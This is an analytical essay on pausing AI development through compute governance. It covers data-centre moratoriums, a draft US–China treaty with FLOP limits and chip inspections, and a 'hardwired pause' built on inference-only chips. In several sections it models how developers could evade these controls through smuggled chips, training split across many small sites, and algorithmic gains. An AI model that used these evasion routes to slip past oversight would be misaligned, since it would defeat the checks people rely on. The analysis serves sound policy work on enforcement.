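A developer can avoid a local ban by moving to the next town. None of the eleven Ohio towns that Trapnell and Ruddock name is in Pike County, where OpenAI has leased about 8 GW. But a developer that moves may need years to find land, power and permits again, and each new ban leaves fewer suitable sites. After the November elections, but before any of the new governors had taken office, OpenAI reportedly discussed lowering its expectations for 2027. Supporters can reasonably say that local opposition slows construction even where it does not prevent it.

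Statewide moratoriums would put more sites off limits, but developers could still build in other states. A national moratorium would push them abroad, which the March bill tries to prevent by banning exports of American chips to AI data centres in countries without comparable laws. Since those laws would have to cover jobs, wealth and subsidies as well as safety, few countries would qualify at first. Gulf states and European allies would lose access to American AI chips along with China. They would probably object strongly, and they would have a reason to buy from Huawei.

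During an American moratorium, China could keep building data centres with its own chips. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If American supply stayed constant and China's doubled every year, China would catch up in just over three years. It might take longer, because China has trouble making enough advanced chips, but a moratorium of several years would still use up an advantage that a limit on training could leave intact.

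Contracted sites would still open under the local bans and under any state moratorium that applied only to new projects. OpenAI could grow several times over on its existing contracts alone. The March bill would also stop unfinished sites. At OpenAI's Ohio site, much of the loss would then fall on the builder and its backers, including Nvidia, because OpenAI pays only for finished capacity.

A shortage of new capacity would also favour companies that already have a lot. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which own most of the world's AI compute, could charge more for it or keep it for their own models. Anthropic would be in a weaker position because it depends on future deliveries and on chips that SpaceX can take back at 90 days' notice, and a new company might not find enough chips at any price. Someone who mainly wants to slow AI may accept this, and a few large developers would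 be easier to supervise than many. But another law would have to provide for that supervision, since a construction moratorium places no duties on the companies that train models.

Krueger accepts that a moratorium on new data centres "isn't enough" to stop AI development. He wants governments to halt production of chips that can train models and replace them with chips that can only run approved models.

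## Two plans to pause AI by controlling chips

Two detailed plans would pause AI development by controlling chips. In November 2025, researchers published a draft international agreement that would keep AI chips in use but put nearly all of them under inspection. A year later, Krueger and a team of 26 researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", which would replace today's AI chips with ones that cannot train AI models.

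### A treaty led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains example treaty text and commentary written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the danger of human extinction from AI. The treaty would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council, and a technical body would coordinate inspections.

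The plan needs both countries because the group thinks an American pause alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A deal between the two without global enforcement might gain a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up. The group concedes that neither government is willing to sign such a treaty today and suggests building up to it in stages.

The treaty would treat training runs according to their size:

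| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code and data in advance, uses only approved methods, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban begins at about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, and a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as self-driving cars and medicine.

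Companies could keep running the models they already have. Between 50 and 100 models were above the 10²⁴ limit by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them, so no treaty could recall them all. The lower limit on further training would instead stop people from improving them much.

### Finding existing chips and following new ones

Inspectors can enforce a training limit only if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to locate every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, put it in a declared facility and register it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers do.

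The figure of 16 comes from the time a small cluster would need to break the ban. Using 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, so they would reach the limit in

**10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2 years**

They would reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, in about a week. The group admits that clusters this small will be difficult to find. Intelligence services can probably locate a site with 10,000 H100s, but it is unclear whether they could locate one with 1,000, and finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

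Tracking new chips should be easier because few companies make them. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the fabrication of its logic and memory to its installation in a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Member countries could normally sell chips to each other but not to non-members. They would need the Executive Council's agreement to sell chipmaking machines, even to each other, because a country could join, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw. The Council could also cap yearly chip production, which would limit the compute overhang when the treaty ended.

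### Checking what a chip is doing

Training and inference use largely the same hardware, so inspectors would also have to check how owners use their declared chips. At first, they would have continuous physical access to the chips, supported by tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what jobs their chips were running, and inspectors could rerun a job to check the declaration.

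Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips. With today's methods, training a large model requires chips to exchange much more data than running one does. A data centre with slow cables between its chips could therefore run models for customers but not train a large one efficiently. If none of these methods gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm they stayed off.

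### Limits on research and penalties

The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. To check compliance, the United States and China would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, so they think governments could monitor a large share of the relevant researchers.

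Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking machines. If any country, member or not, tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, freeze assets and deny visas. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or destroy its data centres by military force. The text requires any such action to be necessary and proportionate, and forbids using it to annex territory or overthrow a government.

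A member could also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the country concerned would have to grant access within 24 hours. But each inspection would need the unanimous approval of the Executive Council, which would at first consist only of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would make the other country suspicious, and both would continue to spy on each other, but the veto is still a serious weakness in a treaty between two countries that do not trust each other.

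### The hardwired pause

Under the plan Krueger summarised in November 2026, factories would switch to "inference-only" chips, which could do nothing except run approved models. Someone who stole or smuggled such a chip could not use it to develop a more capable model. He says this would stop AI development without requiring trust in China or wrecking the American economy.

Engineers could restrict a chip in this way by building the model into its circuits. An ordinary AI chip loads a model's weights from memory, so training can change them, but nobody can change weights that are part of the circuit. The chip company Taalas has already made such a chip, the HC1, which contains a small Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B. It produces nearly 17,000 tokens a second, about 48 times as fast as Nvidia's GPUs, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the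 Bet* (2026). Chinese researchers have proposed a similar design in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025).

Taalas designed the HC1 for speed, and a regulator would have to close at least one loophole in it. The chip accepts a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the model behaves. Developers train adapters separately, so a chip that accepted any adapter could run a model that nobody had approved. The HC1 is also much too small to hold a leading model. Llama 3.1 405B has about 50 times as many parameters as the model on the chip, so a developer would have to divide it among many chips.

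A cryptographic lock is another option. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that generates a random number and keeps working only if an authority returns a licence with a valid digital signature for that number. The chip checks the signature against a key that the manufacturer fixed in its circuits. The number is different each time, so an old licence can't be reused. This lock controls only when a chip works. To control what it runs, and so enforce a hardwired pause, a regulator could in principle sign approved models in the same way, and the chip would run no others. Owners could then switch to a newly approved model without buying new hardware, but anyone who broke the lock might be able to train on the chip.

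The transition would probably take years. Factories could quickly stop making training chips, but a leading chip takes a year or more to design and about four months to make. Until the new chips arrived in large numbers, companies would need their old ones, which can still train models, to serve customers. So governments would need inspections much like the treaty's during the transition, and then a way to collect or disable the old chips.

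A pause would remove one commercial drawback of hardwired chips. Nexithon Technologies doubts that AI models will stay the same long enough to make such chips worthwhile, since new leading models appear every few months and each needs a new chip. If nobody could train a better model, the old chip would stay useful for much longer.

### Could governments find 99.9% of the chips?

Krueger writes that his team's analysis suggests governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of existing chips. This figure is central to the plan because replacing the world's AI hardware would do little good if a country could secretly keep a large stock of old chips.

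Public evidence falls well short of it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips (78%) to a company, but had identified the buildings for only 15%. Even Epoch AI's larger dataset of December 2026 covers less than half of the computing power in operation. Governments could do much better, because they can demand sales records, order owners to register their chips and question employees under oath.

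Smuggled chips are a harder problem. If governments missed only 0.1% of all chips, the hidden stock would be

**0.001 × 20.2 million ≈ 20,000 chips**

At the low end of Epoch AI's estimate, smugglers have taken 300,000 H100-equivalents into mainland China. Governments would have to find about 93% of these, as well as every other chip in the world. It seems they couldn't do this without the Chinese government's active help. Inspectors would need China's permission to look for the chips, even if the plan doesn't require trusting China.

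A remaining 0.1% would also be enough for a large training run. If one developer gathered all 20,000 chips and ran them for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed, the total would be

**20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

This is about three times the compute used to train GPT-4, but only an eighth of that used to train Grok 4. The missing chips would more likely belong to many owners, and satellites could detect a single site with 20,000 of them. A success rate of 99.9% would therefore be enough to prevent a training run at today's frontier, but not to enforce the draft treaty's limit, which about 320 H100s could reach in 90 days.

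Governments themselves might hide chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that states expecting a global ban could stockpile hardware before it begins, or keep inspectors out of military data centres. The treaty, which Barnett co-wrote, allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, where a rival would most want to inspect. It offers asylum to whistleblowers partly for this reason. AI chips usually last only a few years, so secret stocks would gradually wear out if inspectors kept new chips from being added.

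### Which methods are ready?

Most of the methods that could work today rely on people and ordinary equipment. More automatic methods are still at an early stage:

| Method | Status in late 2026 | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, permits and sales records | In use | Can miss small sites |
| Resident inspectors, cameras and seals | In use at nuclear sites | No country has tried them on a rival's AI data centres |
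| Location checks by signal delay | In use on some Nvidia chips | Do not show what a chip is computing |
| Software that recognises training from power use and network traffic | Tested in experiments | Little testing against deliberate disguise |
| Chips with a built-in model | Working chip for a small model | Not yet shown for a leading model |
| Rerunning declared jobs, or cryptographic proof of what a developer trained | Proposed for treaties | Needs trials between parties that distrust each other |
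| On-chip controls that block forbidden work | Mostly proposed | Few designs that a manufacturer could build |

Nuclear inspections show that the second method can operate on a large scale. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals around the world. But a camera can only show that nobody has moved a chip, not what the chip is doing, so inspectors at a data centre would also need measurements of its power use and network traffic.

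On-chip controls could replace many of these inspectors. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) reports that the controls meant to enforce limits "remain largely policy proposals", though Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes a small group of engineers developing technology for a slowdown. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that controls able to withstand a competent state would take two to five years to develop. They had seen no significant progress by late 2025, so they count from then, which gives late 2027 at the earliest and perhaps 2030. A treaty that took effect in 2027 would still have to rely mainly on inspectors.

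Koopmanschap and Barten compared the measures in eight proposals for international agreements. They expect that inspectors could control declared data centres even if the technology works less well than hoped, because cutting the power to a building reliably stops its chips. They expect enforcement to fail first at finding undeclared sites, yet most of the proposals concentrate on monitoring declared chips.

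### Training spread over many small sites

A developer might avoid the treaty's registration rule by dividing a training run among clusters of no more than 16 H100-equivalents. This used to be impractical because ordinary internet connections are thousands of times slower than the cables in a data centre. Newer methods reduce the problem by requiring much less frequent communication between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their results.

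In May 2026, Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled what this would cost a well-funded developer. Rahman also works at MIRI, so this challenge to the treaty came from the institute that wrote it. The model allows two years for each run and assumes household-speed internet:

| Compute reached | Sites | Hardware cost | Compute a normal data centre would need for an equally good model |
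|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty's limit | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴, as for DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | $6.3 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵, the EU's threshold | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵, as for GPT-4 | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵, as for Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶, California's threshold | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

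The last column grows slowly because a small site has too little memory for a large model. The developer has to train a smaller model on far more data than is efficient, which wastes much of the extra computing. Rahman concludes that scattered sites could produce models as capable as today's frontier models, but these figures are only weak evidence for that. For $3.8 billion, the developer gets the equivalent of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is close to the total used to train GPT-4 and less than a twentieth of Grok 4's. Better training methods would make the new model much stronger than GPT-4, but they would also help a developer with a normal data centre.

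The larger scenarios are also uncertain. The biggest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half of what the cheapest scenario requires. The efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, but the last scenario involves thousands of sites. It also assumes unlimited good training data. The threat to the treaty's own limit is much better established, because training across two sites with 32 H100s between them is only a modest extrapolation from completed runs.

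How worrying this is depends on what a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could do. The treaty's authors set the limit below the level at which they expected danger with the methods of 2025, so a small violation would not produce superintelligence. A developer trying to reach the frontier in secret would need far more sites, and each one adds a chance of discovery. Suppose each site had a 1% chance per year of being found, independently of the others. Over two years, the chance of discovering at least one would be about 4% with two sites, and with 34 it would be

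**1 − 0.99^(34 × 2) ≈ 50%**

With 4,706 sites, discovery would be almost certain. A developer could shorten the run to reduce the risk, but finishing in six months instead of two years would take at least four times as many sites.

Rahman recommends registering chips individually, limiting the memory as well as the speed of unregistered clusters, and paying close attention to whistleblowers and financial records. The treaty's text already includes a memory limit, which would rule out several of the modelled arrangements, but not the cheapest. Slowing internet connections or watching traffic would probably achieve little.

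The hardwired pause would make such training harder over time because nobody could buy new chips for it. In the short run, the pause would be just as vulnerable to it as the other plan. The 34-site run needs only about 544 chips, and a hidden 0.1% of today's chips could supply more than 30 runs of that size.

### Better algorithms

Improved training methods are a more serious threat to both plans, because they shrink the amount of hardware a violator has to hide. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. A single unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. It could therefore produce a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today once methods had become 100 times as efficient. If the yearly improvement factor is *g*, that happens after

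**ln(100) ÷ ln(g) years**

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until methods are 100 times as efficient |
|---|---|
| 60-fold | about 1 year |
| 3-fold | about 4 years |
| 1.5-fold | about 11 years |

The last row uses the rate of progress that Rahman assumes would continue despite the treaty's research limits. On that assumption, the limits would more than double the training ban's useful life compared with threefold progress. But 11 years is still much shorter than the decades that Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last. The technical body could keep lowering the thresholds, but it would have to find ever smaller clusters. Eventually, the thresholds might have to cover ordinary gaming computers, and Scher and colleagues think monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible.

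They recognise that restricting research is normally a bad idea but defend it here, arguing that limiting chips alone would let capabilities keep growing through better methods. A sudden discovery is especially dangerous because it gives little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

Tracking researchers would also work less well if AI systems did the research. The treaty concentrates on training because, when the group wrote it, it was not obvious to them that running existing models could bring superintelligence much closer. This assumption looks weaker now that Anthropic expects AI to speed up the company's progress dramatically. A treaty negotiated today might therefore have to control which tasks existing models perform, as well as prevent new training.

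Stopping the use of a trained model would be much harder than stopping the training of a new one. Barnett points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. A country also couldn't easily prove that it had deleted a dangerous model, because the weights can fit on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett therefore argues against waiting until models are clearly dangerous before building the systems needed for a pause.

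The hardwired pause has some advantage here. Researchers usually test a new training method by training models with it, so removing the chips would slow their experiments without anyone having to watch the researchers. They could still run small experiments on consumer hardware, and an approved model could still help them with theory and code. Regulators could approve only models that are poor at AI research, but that might exclude many of the most useful coding models now on sale.

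### Misuse by governments

Both plans would give governments a lot of power over computing. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese inspectors could refuse permission for a medium-sized training run in any member country, and officials would take an interest in where researchers worked. The Executive Council might also be able to disable chips remotely. Countries other than the United States and China would have no vote on the Council unless its members admitted them.

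The rules on force are especially open to abuse. Under the text, any unauthorised run above its limits is presumed to aim at superintelligence, and a member may act on "credible evidence" of such work. A hostile government could present a fairly small violation as preparation for a global catastrophe. Members would have to try other measures first and explain their actions publicly, which would offer some protection, but powerful countries have often interpreted self-defence broadly.

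Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence could dominate everyone else. They think one to ten people might hold that control. They also suggest narrow legal powers, openness and shared control between countries. This is a strong reply for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but a reader who thinks it is decades away or impossible would be concerned mainly about the plan's surveillance.

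A hardwired pause would need less surveillance after the transition, since the chips would prevent training. But the officials who approved models would decide which AI everyone else could use. A government could approve only models that repeated its propaganda, and if the model were built into the circuit, users could not change it for the life of the chip.

### What would happen to chips, orders and revenue?

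For AI companies, the two plans differ most in how they treat hardware:

| | Draft agreement | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|
| Chips already bought | Owners keep them and can run existing models under inspection | Inference-only chips eventually replace them |
| Outstanding orders | Makers can deliver to declared sites in member countries, within any production cap | Makers stop producing training chips, so buyers must switch or cancel |
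| Revenue of AI developers | Sales of existing models continue | Sales of approved models continue |
| Revenue of chipmakers | Sales continue, but research on faster chips stops | Sales of current AI chips stop, and a new market opens |

The treaty paper acknowledges that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but gives no figure. The effect on developers would depend on whether they could find customers for the chips they now use for research. Anthropic's cloud suppliers could still deliver the capacity it had ordered, so Anthropic would probably still owe them the minimum payments. It would then have to cover those payments by selling models that no longer improved.

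These costs would be much higher if the inspections did not work well enough, because the treaty would then require owners to switch off their chips. Developers would lose their revenue as well as their ability to train models. They therefore have a financial interest in reliable verification, which would let them keep selling during a pause.

The hardwired pause would shift more of the loss to the owners and makers of chips. The hardware sold by the end of 2025 probably cost several hundred billion dollars, and lenders have accepted some of it as collateral. Chips that owners must soon hand in would be worth little as collateral. Nvidia would lose its main product unless it could quickly design a replacement, while AMD might benefit from its August 2026 agreement to buy Taalas. Some developers could leave their contracts more easily than under the treaty, since Anthropic's Microsoft contract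 and OpenAI's Ohio lease do not require them to pay for capacity that is never delivered. The wording of each contract would determine whether inference-only chips count as the promised capacity.

In return for these losses, the hardwired pause would be harder to break. If a country left the treaty with a site like Colossus 1 on its territory, the 220,000 GPUs there could match GPT-4's training compute in less than three days. A country that abandoned a completed hardwired pause would still have its chip factories, but it would need months to produce training chips before it could start a large run. Scher and colleagues considered getting rid of the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that the extra safety was not clearly worth losing the chips' benefits.
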